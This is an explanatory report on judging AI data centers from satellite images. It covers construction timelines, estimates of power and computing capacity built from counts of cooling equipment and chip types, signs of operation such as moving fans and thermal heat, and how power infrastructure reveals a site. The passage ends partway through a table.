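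In an April 2025 release, which the news site Mid-East.Info published as *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Khazna described the steel structures as "now complete". The Federation's analyst says this was impossible, because the foundations were unfinished on April 3 and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. If the analyst is right, Khazna was either optimistic or timed the release to make the project look further along than it was.

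A builder could hardly have laid the missing foundations and put up the steel for a hall that size in the 18 days between the picture and the release. But the analyst concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It could have meant the frame of one part of the building, since the same sentence goes on to discuss the "initial project phase". It could also have meant steel that a factory had finished but not yet delivered, which would be a loose but not absurd use of "complete" for a modular design.

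The dark layer visible in May and June may also be a roof. The analyst takes it for part of the foundation, probably asphalt or a waterproofing membrane, but flat roofs have waterproofing too, and from directly overhead a roof deck can look a lot like a floor slab. If the layer was a roof, the thin metal on top in August could be supports for rooftop machinery, and much of the steel underneath would have been standing within weeks of the release. Shadows would help settle this, because a roof 15 m up casts a much longer shadow than a slab.

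Even then, the bare ground on April 3 makes it very unlikely that the whole building's frame was finished that month. So the Federation is probably right that the claim was false in its plain sense. Its suggestion that Khazna timed the release strategically is much weaker, because images can't show a motive.

The delay is clear from Khazna's own dates, without interpreting the images. The company first planned to have the building operating by the third quarter of 2025, then planned to complete a first phase in December 2026, a slip of at least 15 months. Epoch AI still listed the building as due in December when it updated its Stargate UAE page on November 23, 2026. If Khazna meets the new date, the project will have taken 26 months from its announcement, which is within the Federation's normal range.

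News coverage added little independent evidence. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated the steel claim and attributed it to the company, so counting the article and the release as two sources would count Khazna twice. A later certificate from the Uptime Institute, which rates data centers for reliability, also adds little because it covers the design documents and not the finished building, according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*.

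### Delays across a whole country

The same comparison is possible for hundreds of projects at once. A Financial Times analysis based on SynMax's data, published on April 16, 2026, found that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. These projects were due in 2026 and likely to be more than three months late. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews on the ground.

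Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes two of the cases. In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle is building a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI, due in the second half of 2026. Pictures from early April showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, also for OpenAI, one building was under construction.

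OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all replied that the work was on schedule. The pictures of Shackelford are hard to reconcile with the public date. At Sightline's typical pace of 12 to 18 months, a building on a plot that was bare ground in April 2026 would be finished between April and October 2027. The companies may be working to private schedules that differ from the announced ones, in which case their denials could be true even if the public date is wrong.

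SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* counts more than 2,600 projects at about 680 locations, or nearly four per location, so a "project" is often one building or phase. If the Financial Times counted the same way, the 40% of projects could represent a much larger or smaller share of the power capacity.

A similar claim from Sightline shows how much estimates of delays depend on which projects are counted. In February 2026 it warned that up to half of the data center projects due that year could face delays, with as much as 11 GW still showing no signs of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the version that spread in the press, that half of the US capacity due in 2026 was delayed or canceled. Sightline counted only about 5 GW of that capacity as under construction, but by SemiAnalysis's count two large companies alone were building more. Many of the projects without construction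 were never plausible. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work there.

SemiAnalysis had already discounted such projects, and its forecast of the capacity that the largest companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% over six months. Its criticism is not aimed at SynMax, though the two firms sell competing data. Their findings can both be right, because many projects can miss their announced dates without changing a forecast that did not rely on them.

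A halt in construction is harder to interpret than slow progress. Epoch AI observed that work on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025 and concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. From the pictures alone, the cause could have been money, permits, power or a change of mind. Microsoft said it was reviewing the project's scope and how recent changes in technology might affect the design, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. Later pictures support this explanation, showing that by May 2026 the builders had regraded the ground northwest of the first two buildings for a new layout of nine buildings, which Epoch AI expects to be running in May 2028.

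## Estimating power and computing capacity from an image

The cooling machines that help identify a data center also indicate its size, because a building can't run more chips than its cooling can handle. An observer who knows how much heat each machine can remove can add up their capacity and estimate the building's IT power. Converting that power into computing capacity requires knowing or guessing which chips the building holds.

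### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI describes its version of the method in enough detail for others to follow. The analyst identifies the type of cooling machine, counts the machines and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and each machine's footprint. A regression then estimates how much heat one machine can remove, in megawatts. Epoch AI fitted the regression to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that size predicts capacity well. For an air-cooled chiller, the regression uses the number of fans, which is 24 on each chiller at Stargate Abilene. Cooling towers need a separate model.

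Two formulas turn this into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the machines also remove. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* attributes 60 to 80% of non-IT power to the cooling system and the rest to electrical losses, lighting and small uses. At a peak PUE of 1.4, each 100 MW of IT power comes with 40 MW of other consumption, of which 8 to 16 MW is extra heat to remove. The overhead would then be roughly 1.08 to 1.16, so a wrong guess within this range changes the answer by only a few percent.

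The peak PUE matters more for facility power. Under Epoch AI's defaults, 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, 100 MW of IT power corresponds to 120 or 140 MW of facility power. The group chose these defaults after looking at several published averages: 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, 1.35 for a typical site that rents space to other companies, and 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025. The 1.4 default looks a little low beside the 1.44 average, since a peak should be slightly higher than an average, but the 1.44 figure includes many older buildings that were not designed for AI. Air cooling tends to need a higher value than evaporative cooling, so an observer who has identified the cooling machines can improve on the default.

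### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the fans are 5.5 m across. From these numbers, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document offers a check. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, and by industry convention 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

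144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by 0.6%. Such close agreement is probably partly luck, because even the fan measurement is less precise than that. If capacity rises with the area of the fan, misjudging the diameter by one 30 cm pixel changes the result by about 11%.

The agreement also covers only the first half of the method. The permit gives the water flow, and the conventional conversion to heat removed assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) on each pass through the tower. If it cooled by half as much, the same towers would remove half the heat. The image and the permit therefore give matching estimates of how much heat the towers can remove under standard conditions, which may be much more than the building needs.

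At Omaha, cooling capacity apparently far exceeds what the IT load requires. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three operating buildings at 79 MW of IT power each. Dividing one building's 210.5 MW of cooling capacity by any overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW, more than twice as much. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or it may run the towers well below their rating. The 79 MW is also an estimate and could be low. But if it is about right, an observer with only the image and the formula would have overestimated this building's IT power by a factor of at least 2.2, despite measuring the towers almost perfectly.

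The estimate also depends on the date of the image. On July 29, 2024, the second building had three cooling towers installed, and the builders were still finishing the rest that autumn. An estimate of its final size from the July image would have been too low. The third building's towers are unusually far apart, which might suggest that more are coming. Epoch AI's analysts saw no other sign of that in May 2026 and assumed the set was complete.

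### From megawatts to chips

A chip's rated power is only part of the IT power that it needs. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network parts, and the hall contains IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI allows for these with two multipliers:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The IT overhead is 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72. For Nvidia chips, the server overhead comes from Nvidia's data sheets. For other makers' chips, the group replaces both multipliers with a single factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 W needs 1,740 W of IT power. That factor also comes from the Nvidia system, and the factor for a Chinese server could differ.

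Each chip's peak 8-bit performance then gives the computing capacity:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Estimates of computing capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that most uses can't exploit, and the quoted number is double the relevant one. Nvidia's product names can cause the same error, because a GB200 contains two B200 chips. A GB200 NVL72 server therefore has 36 GB200s but 72 B200s. When an industry source mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 B200s.

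If a site with 100 MW of IT power has Nvidia's B300 chips, the best guide to power per chip is Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, added 206 MW and 100,800 B300s there on November 1, 2026. That is 2,044 W of IT power per chip, or 1,793 W in the server multiplied by the overhead of 1.14. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, a comparable figure comes from the company's Horinger campus, where Epoch AI expects a building to open in December 2026 and add 46 MW and about 29,800 chips (*Huawei Horinger*). That is 1,544 W per chip, which at a factor of 1.74 implies a rating of about 890 W for the chip alone. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one 910C performs at about 0.76 H100-equivalents.

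| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip, with overheads | 2,044 W | 1,544 W |
| Chips on 100 MW | 48,900 | 64,800 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.53 | 0.76 |
| H100-equivalents on 100 MW | 124,000 | 49,000 |

The Huawei site would have a third more chips but only 40% of the computing capacity, so mistaking one chip for the other would make the capacity estimate wrong by a factor of 2.5.

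When nobody has disclosed a data center's chips, Epoch AI infers their type from the site's owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company has bought over time and allows three months for installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses two generations of Google's own TPU chips. This could be circular because some of the chip ownership estimates, such as those for xAI, come from Epoch AI's study of the same company's data centers. Epoch AI says it infers chip types using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

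At Omaha, the estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on which chips the analysts infer are inside. Epoch AI's timeline lists each of the five existing and expected buildings at 79 MW of IT power. It puts the first, which opened in April 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third, from June 2026, at 111,000, and the fifth, expected in July 2028, at 401,000. These buildings could look almost identical from above. Google could also replace the chips in the oldest building with newer ones, and if those worked with the existing cooling, little might change outside.

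The chip estimates are also much less stable than the power estimates. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its estimate of IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The analysts had lowered their estimate of the number of 910Cs from 100,700 to 22,800 and added three other types of chip, including 83,600 of Nvidia's H20.

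### How far off the power estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling machine's real capacity can be as much as double or as little as half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on the conditions under which the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images don't show fan speed, for example, so the modelers have to assume typical values.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It has obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites and calls its estimates for both near-perfect. At other sites, it compared the model's predictions with different reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. The group estimates that a given IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range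 is 71 to 140 MW.

The 77% to 118% range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher before the analysts tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model nearly always fits the data it was tuned on. A better test would be to predict the power of new sites before getting their reference values. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy than matching metered power.

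The factor of 1.4 is more believable because it is wider than any of the errors that remained after tuning. A prediction at 77% of the true value, for example, is too low by a factor of 1.3. But reference values exist only for sites whose owners or regulators have published something, and most of the database is American. The error for a secret site could easily be larger than 1.4, since its builder might use unfamiliar machines or install an unusual amount of spare cooling. Nobody has measured that error, because a secret site would have no reference value.

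Adding up the estimates for several buildings cancels little of the error if the buildings share a design. If a campus has eight identical halls and the model overestimates the chillers at one of them by 30%, it overestimates them at all eight by 30%. Errors cancel better in a national total because the sites have different designs.

These figures also assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. The 1.5 GW estimate for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site came from applying the cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers. Evaporation removes much more heat per fan than blown air does, so the model greatly overestimated each fan's capacity. The result was implausibly high, but the analysts might have missed a 50% error from the same cause because it would have looked plausible.

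The relation between fans and megawatts may also change soon. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's next systems will accept cooling water as warm as 45°C, even though they use twice the power, and that "no water chillers are necessary". The institute disagrees about the chillers, as its title shows. But if operators run warmer water, each outdoor fan can remove more heat because the temperature difference between the water and the air is larger. A regression based on today's machines and temperatures would then underestimate the power of new sites.

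The model doesn't cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans. For these, the observer has to start from a permit, a company statement or the power supply.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The best protection against a bad cooling estimate is a second estimate from something else. If the number and type of chips are known, the chip formula can be run backwards:

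IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Epoch AI trusts this more than the cooling model but can seldom use it, because companies rarely publish the number of chips.

Abilene is unusually well documented. Its substations and gas turbines are visible, and Epoch AI has six estimates of its power capacity, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

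The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest, which is good agreement for such different kinds of evidence. Choosing 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, is still a judgment. The midpoint is about 165 MW, which would add 140 MW across the site's eight buildings, more than the whole planned capacity of the Ajman data center. The six sources may also not be fully independent, since a developer sizes the substations, turbines and chillers from one design. If Abilene's builders had left room for expansion, several of the estimates would be too high.

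At a peak PUE of 1.4, a building that draws 147 MW of facility power has 105 MW of IT power. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 421 MW of IT power for the site, which is four buildings at that rate. The other four had roofs and looked structurally complete, but the analysts had not confirmed that they were running. By November 1, Epoch AI counted all eight and listed 824 MW, or 103 MW per building. The total nearly doubled because twice as many buildings were assumed to be running, while the estimate per building changed by about 2%.

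Agreement with a published figure means less when the estimate is very broad. For the first Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and calls this in line with the published 300 MW. The same range would also have been in line with 220 or 480 MW, so an observer could use it to rule out a 50 MW or 1,000 MW site but could learn little else from it.

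### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said that the number and type of chips and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image. The Federation calls this view conservative. It agrees that satellites can't see chips or other indoor hardware, but says analysts can still use images to verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity.

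The results since then favor the Federation on power capacity. An estimate usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, which matters a great deal to a grid planner or an intelligence analyst. Heim and Pilz are still right about power consumption, because an ordinary image can show how much heat the cooling equipment could remove but not how hard it is working. Even the cooling capacity can be well above what the chips need, as the Omaha towers suggest.

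They are also right about the type of chip, which no published method identifies from outside a building. Epoch AI gets it from disclosures or purchase data, so its success doesn't refute a claim about images alone. The number of chips can be estimated from the power if the type is known, but is otherwise uncertain. In the example above, the two chip types gave counts of 48,900 and 64,800, a fairly modest difference. Computing capacity is much harder to estimate. If an image suggests 100 MW of IT power, with the usual error of a factor of 1.4, and the chips could be either B300s or 910Cs, the capacity could be anywhere from 35,000 to 173,000 H100-equivalents.

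Heim and Pilz were writing about the spread of computing power, and for that purpose their objection mostly stands. A government that wants to know whether restricted chips have reached another country needs to know which chips a building contains, and an image doesn't show that. Epoch AI's method for filling this gap works best for companies whose purchases are known, such as Google and Microsoft. It works badly for an unknown owner with smuggled chips, who wouldn't appear in the sales data under the right name.

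An image is more useful for setting an upper limit. A building that can remove only 140 MW of heat can't run 500 MW of chips at full load. If the observer assumes the most efficient chip on the market, the cooling gives a maximum for the computing capacity, and a builder can't exceed it by using less efficient chips. The observer has to raise this limit with each generation of chips, though. Epoch AI projects that in Omaha, a building that opens in 2028 will support about ten times as much computing capacity per megawatt as the one that opened in 2024.

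### The owner, the user and the workload

Estimates of computing capacity depend on the type of chip, and the main clue to that is who owns the chips, which is often a guess. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner of the chips at a Cedar Rapids site that belongs to the developer QTS. The same revision changed the expected mix of chips and cut the projected computing capacity by 39%, from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, but left the projected power unchanged.

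The company that uses a data center can also be different from the one that owns it. AI companies rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus site, in Memphis, and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. An observer could not learn this from the site's chillers or turbines. Some buildings have several users, and it is just as hard to see how the chips are divided among them.

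An image also cannot show whether a site's chips are training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit performance because it believes most of the largest training runs use that format. Answering questions is more likely to use a 4-bit format, and chips that perform equally at 8 bits may not do so at 4. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore differ in what they can do, even if every step in estimating the number of chips from the fans was correct.

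## Telling whether a finished site is running

A data center can have all its cooling equipment installed and still not be running, as happened at Microsoft's Fairwater site and at the hall in Vineland, New Jersey. To tell whether it is running, an observer has to look for machines that are moving or warm.

### Moving fans

An ordinary optical image can show that a fan is turning, because many high-resolution satellites record red, green and blue at slightly different moments. The camera has separate rows of detectors for each color, and as the satellite moves along its orbit, each row passes over a given spot a fraction of a second after the previous one. Software then overlays the three images. Stationary objects line up and keep their true color, but moving fan blades appear in a different place in each image, which leaves colored ghosts around the fan.

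Suppose a cooling-tower fan 5.5 m across, the size of those at Google's Omaha site, turns twice a second. Its blade tips move at about 35 m per second, so in a hundredth of a second they travel about 35 cm, just over one pixel in an image with 30 cm pixels. It is harder to tell whether the small fans on chillers are spinning. Satellites usually record color in pixels about four times as wide as their black-and-white ones, so a fan 1 m across may not fill a single color pixel.

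Epoch AI often relies on these colored artifacts. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites artifacts on many of the cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances as "strong evidence" that two buildings are operational, and lists the site at 133 MW of IT power. The evidence in *Meta Huntsville* is weaker, because only a few fans on the first building have artifacts, construction equipment is still on the site, and the land around the second building is unfinished. Epoch AI interprets this as the final phase of construction and counts 0 MW. *CoreWeave Chester VA* bases its judgment of one building in Virginia on the cooling-tower fans alone.

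Counting Huntsville as zero is sensible but probably too simple. Contractors test fans before a building opens, so a few moving fans would be expected during commissioning, but also if the first few rows of chips were already running.

Spinning fans are better evidence that a site is running than still fans are that it is idle. Some machines are spares, and on a cool day a lightly loaded building may need only a few of its fans. Spinning fans can also mislead, because wind can turn an idle one. The method can't be used on buildings with no visible fans, such as Amazon's standard halls. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for it.

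### Vapor, cars and construction traffic

A cooling tower gives off warm, moist air. In cold or humid weather, some of the moisture condenses into a white plume that an optical satellite can see. On a hot, dry day the vapor stays invisible even if the tower is working at full capacity, and air-cooled chillers don't produce a plume in any weather. A plume is therefore good evidence that a tower is removing heat, but a missing plume is only weak evidence that the site is idle.

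Parked cars are poor evidence by themselves that a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they show only that staff are probably on site, and before the site opens those staff may be electricians still fitting out the building. The cars at Eagle Mountain are useful evidence mainly because the fans there were also moving.

The end of construction traffic is no more reliable a sign that a site is running. Cranes and contractors' trucks can leave months before the chips arrive, or stay after the site opens. In October 2025, when the first Colossus site was already operating, the Federation's analyst saw an unpaved lot there with what looked like mobile containers, probably for storage or construction. Some of the doubt about Huntsville comes from equipment that could be there only for the second building.

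The Federation considers optical images better for following construction than activity, partly because little changes outside a finished building. That view is somewhat too pessimistic, at least for an observer who can buy a recent, sharp picture and look for fan ghosts. Epoch AI also sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to decide whether a site is running.

### What a thermal sensor measures

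Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The total is

radiated power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A perfect emitter at 27°C, or 300 kelvin, radiates 459 watts per square metre. Warming it by one degree adds about 6 watts, or 1.3%.

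A satellite measures part of this radiation, at wavelengths that pass through clear air. Software converts the reading into a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give the same reading. UP42 lists brightness temperature as the product for SatVu's satellites. Bare metal has a low emissivity, so a shiny chiller housing can look colder than it is. SatVu's sensors work in the mid-wave infrared, according to ESA. Hot objects stand out well at those wavelengths, but reflected sunlight interferes during the day.

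Thermal satellites measure the temperature of surfaces, not the air, as *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses. This makes data centers harder to detect, because their cooling systems are built to put heat into the air. The plumes from air-cooled sites can be 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings, according to Gizmodo's *Data Centers Can Make Neighborhoods Up to 4 Degrees Hotter, Study Finds*. A satellite detects such a plume mostly through the metal, roofs and ground that the plume warms.

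Sunlight causes the most confusion in thermal images, because it can make even an empty warehouse's roof very hot by noon. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) reports that densely forested land is 10 to 20°C cooler than urban surfaces by day, and that the difference may reverse at night. By the end of the night, the warehouse roof has lost most of the day's heat, while running equipment is still warm. A thermal image taken just before dawn is therefore much better evidence of operation than one taken at midday.

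Evaporative cooling hides part of a site's heat even at night. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a tower that removed 10 MW entirely by evaporation would use about 4 litres of water a second, or 350,000 litres a day. The tower stays fairly cool because the vapor carries the heat away and releases it only when it condenses, perhaps in a cloud many kilometres away. A site with cooling towers would therefore rank below an air-cooled site of the same power if sites were ranked by temperature.

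### How pixel size dilutes the heat

Ten megawatts of heat, released over one hectare, comes to

10,000,000 W ÷ 10,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²

which is comparable to full sunlight. That makes the site sound easier to see than it is. Sunlight warms the surface it falls on, whereas most of a data center's heat rises with the air.

The table gives a rough idea of what remains visible, assuming the cooling machines cover 500 square metres of the hectare, look 10°C warmer than their surroundings and all fall within one pixel. The exception is HotSat-2, SatVu's current satellite. Its pixels are smaller than the machines, so its figures are for a pixel that a machine fills.

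| Sensor and pixel width | 10 MW averaged over the area | Apparent warming of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2, 3.5 m | 20,000 W/m² | 10°C |
| ECOSTRESS, 70 m | 2,000 W/m² | 1°C |
| Landsat, 100 m | 1,000 W/m² | 0.5°C |
| MODIS, 500 m processed grid | 40 W/m² | 0.02°C |
| MODIS, 1 km | 10 W/m² | 0.005°C |

ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, and MODIS is an older NASA sensor that covers the whole Earth. A 10 MW site would be easy to detect with HotSat-2, borderline with Landsat and undetectable with MODIS. A temperature difference of half a degree is smaller than the usual daytime difference between a pale roof and a dark one.

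The size of the site matters in the same way. The same 10 MW spread over ten hectares is only 100 watts per square metre. Stargate Abilene has eight buildings of about 147 MW each on 3.5 square kilometres. At full load, that averages 336 watts per square metre across the campus, a third of full sunlight, so even a fairly coarse sensor might detect it.

### Heat studies from the air and the ground

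The largest satellite study of data-center heat shows how easily an observer can mistake a building for the activity inside it. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used MODIS data from 2004 to 2024 on a 500 m grid. They started with more than 11,000 sites, kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, and had 6,733 data points after removing bad ones. For each site, they compared the surface temperature in the month it opened with the average for the preceding months:

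warming = temperature in the opening month − average over the previous k months

With five years of earlier data (k = 60), the average rise was 2.07°C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C. The paper also reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away. If servers caused this warming, free images would be enough to date when any data center opened.

The servers almost certainly did not cause the warming. The science communicator Andy Masley points out that a new building replaces grass with roofs and pavement, which can be 20°C hotter in the sun. If they cover 25,000 square metres, a tenth of a 500 m grid cell, that difference raises the cell's average by 2°C even with no servers running. The study did not compare data centres with warehouses or shops, which would have revealed this effect.

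Masley also calculates that a 100 MW data center emits too little heat to explain the study's result. The study reports that the ground is 1.5°C warmer at a distance of 1.6 km. Each degree of warming makes the ground lose at least another 10 watts per square metre, so keeping it 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square metre. Even if all the data center's heat went into the ground within 1.6 km, it would supply only 12.5. Masley thinks 2 to 5% is a generous estimate of the share that reaches the ground, which would warm it by only 0.02 to 0.05°C.

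The temperature jumps in the month of opening, but builders finish the roof well before then, and Masley acknowledges having no good explanation. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump either, because, as the Uptime Institute notes, operators bring sites up to power gradually. Most of the rises also fell between 1.5 and 2.4°C, although data centers differ enormously in power and paved area. Something in the opening dates or the data processing may be responsible.

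Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan news outlet, designed a much better test, which the Pulitzer Center published in 2026. The outlet used 32,861 Landsat temperature readings to study a single data center in Pando with a maximum capacity of 12 MW. It compared 2000–2013, before construction, with 2017–2025, when the site was operating. A nearby post office depot and textile warehouse served as controls, and the statistical model accounted for changes in vegetation and paving.

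The site became 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of this was a background trend, and most of the rest came from replacing plants with a building and pavement. In the model, the servers and their cooling accounted for only 0.32°C. This is close to the table's half degree for a Landsat pixel, although that figure depends on assumed temperatures and areas.

The change in temperature with distance also supports the reporters' interpretation. The temperature fell steadily away from the two warehouses but stayed about the same for the first 150 m around the data center, as one would expect if fans were blowing warm air over the neighboring ground. The satellite passed at 10:30 in the morning, when sunlight complicates the comparison, and one of the four server rooms was empty when the reporters visited.

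The result is plausible, but the reported probability of less than one in a billion that it arose by chance overstates the certainty. Thousands of readings reduce random error, but the comparison still covers only one data center and two control buildings. If something else changed at the site around the time it opened, the change could appear in the model as an effect of the servers. The reporters also needed years of data to isolate a difference of a third of a degree, so an observer can't use the method to determine which month a site started running.

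Direct measurements on the ground leave less doubt that a site is giving off heat. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around data centers in the Phoenix area from June to October 2025. The air downwind was up to 4°F (2.2°C) warmer, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Wiss' *Data Centers Are Raising Neighborhood Temperatures, New Research Shows* (2026) reports that the four sites had capacities of 36 to 169 MW and mostly used air cooling. However, a foreign observer can't drive around a secret site to take such measurements.

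A single Landsat image is much weaker evidence that a data center is running. Friedland (2025) found the QTS Atlanta 1 data center visibly warmer than the infrastructure around it in one such image. Without an earlier image or a comparable empty building, the difference could come from the roof rather than from running equipment. No peer-reviewed satellite study seems to have separated a data center's operating heat from the heat of the building itself.

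### SatVu's images

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, called infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. SatVu had no working satellite at the time. Its first, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to eoPortal's *Satellite Vu*.

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released HotSat-1's picture of the Rockdale cryptocurrency mine and said it revealed "near-real-time activity". *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that the picture was most likely two years old by then. SatVu said the warmth of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were running, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026).

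That is believable, because the warm and cold machines in the picture have the same weather and much the same design. But it is a vendor's interpretation of its own image, and SatVu's later sales article about the picture includes no meter readings or operator's records to check it against.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026), SatVu tells investors that thermal images often reveal the start of operation days or weeks before an announcement, and promises monitoring "regardless of weather". However, cloud can block thermal imaging, and SatVu had no satellite in service when it published the article.

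HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026. Its first images, published in May, covered energy sites. One showed a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026). It is encouraging that the thermal image predates the announcement, but SatVu chose and published it afterward. A fair test would record judgments about many sites before any announcements and count the mistakes.

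Even fewer results have been published for data centers. UP42's listing includes a HotSat-2 picture of a data center in Abilene, Texas, but nobody seems to have published an analysis that compares such pictures with known opening dates or loads. Stargate Abilene would be a good site for that comparison because Epoch AI has tracked its eight buildings separately as they opened.

### From operation to load

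If some cooling machines are warm before dawn and identical ones beside them are cold, the warm ones are almost certainly working. Working out how many megawatts they are removing is much harder. For an air-cooled machine,

heat removed = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1°C takes about 1,200 joules, so removing 10 MW of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 830 cubic metres a second. If the load doubles and the fans move twice as much air, the exhaust is no warmer. A thermal image gives at best a clue to the temperature rise, and neither thermal nor optical images show the fan speed.

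An observer can roughly estimate a building's load by counting warm chillers. If 20 of 40 are warm, the building may be running at about half its cooling capacity. But the operator may instead run all 40 at half speed, and then the whole building would look active at the same load. Wind and outdoor temperature also affect how warm the chillers look. Repeated night images in similar weather could probably show a site going from empty to half full, but are unlikely to distinguish 60% load from 80%. For a more precise estimate, an observer would have to calibrate the images against metered power at similar sites.

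Heat also doesn't identify the industry. SatVu hopes to monitor steelworks, cement plants and gas flares with the same satellites. Their furnaces and flames are far hotter than a chiller, so an analyst with sharp images can usually distinguish them from a data center. In a Landsat pixel, however, a small, very hot source and a large, slightly warm one can produce the same average. Cold-storage warehouses, chemical plants and the air-cooled condensers of power stations look more like data centers, because they too can have rows of fans blowing out warm air day and night.

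A cryptocurrency mine is the hardest to rule out. Repeated images might help, because a miner has more reason to switch off when electricity is expensive than the owner of costly AI chips does. But a mine with cheap, steady power would look the same in every thermal image, and the observer would have to return to the evidence from backup generators and documents.

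## Reading power lines, substations and electricity demand

A warm chiller shows that a data center is already running. The electricity supply can reveal the site much earlier, because the developer has to arrange it before turning on any chips.

The developer first asks a utility or grid operator for a connection, often years ahead. Engineers check whether the existing lines can carry the extra load, and the utility builds new ones if they can't. The substation and its transformers come next. Once the chips are running, the site, unlike a town, draws about the same power at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m.

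| Sign | Visible from above? | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | No | The utility, which sometimes publishes the size |
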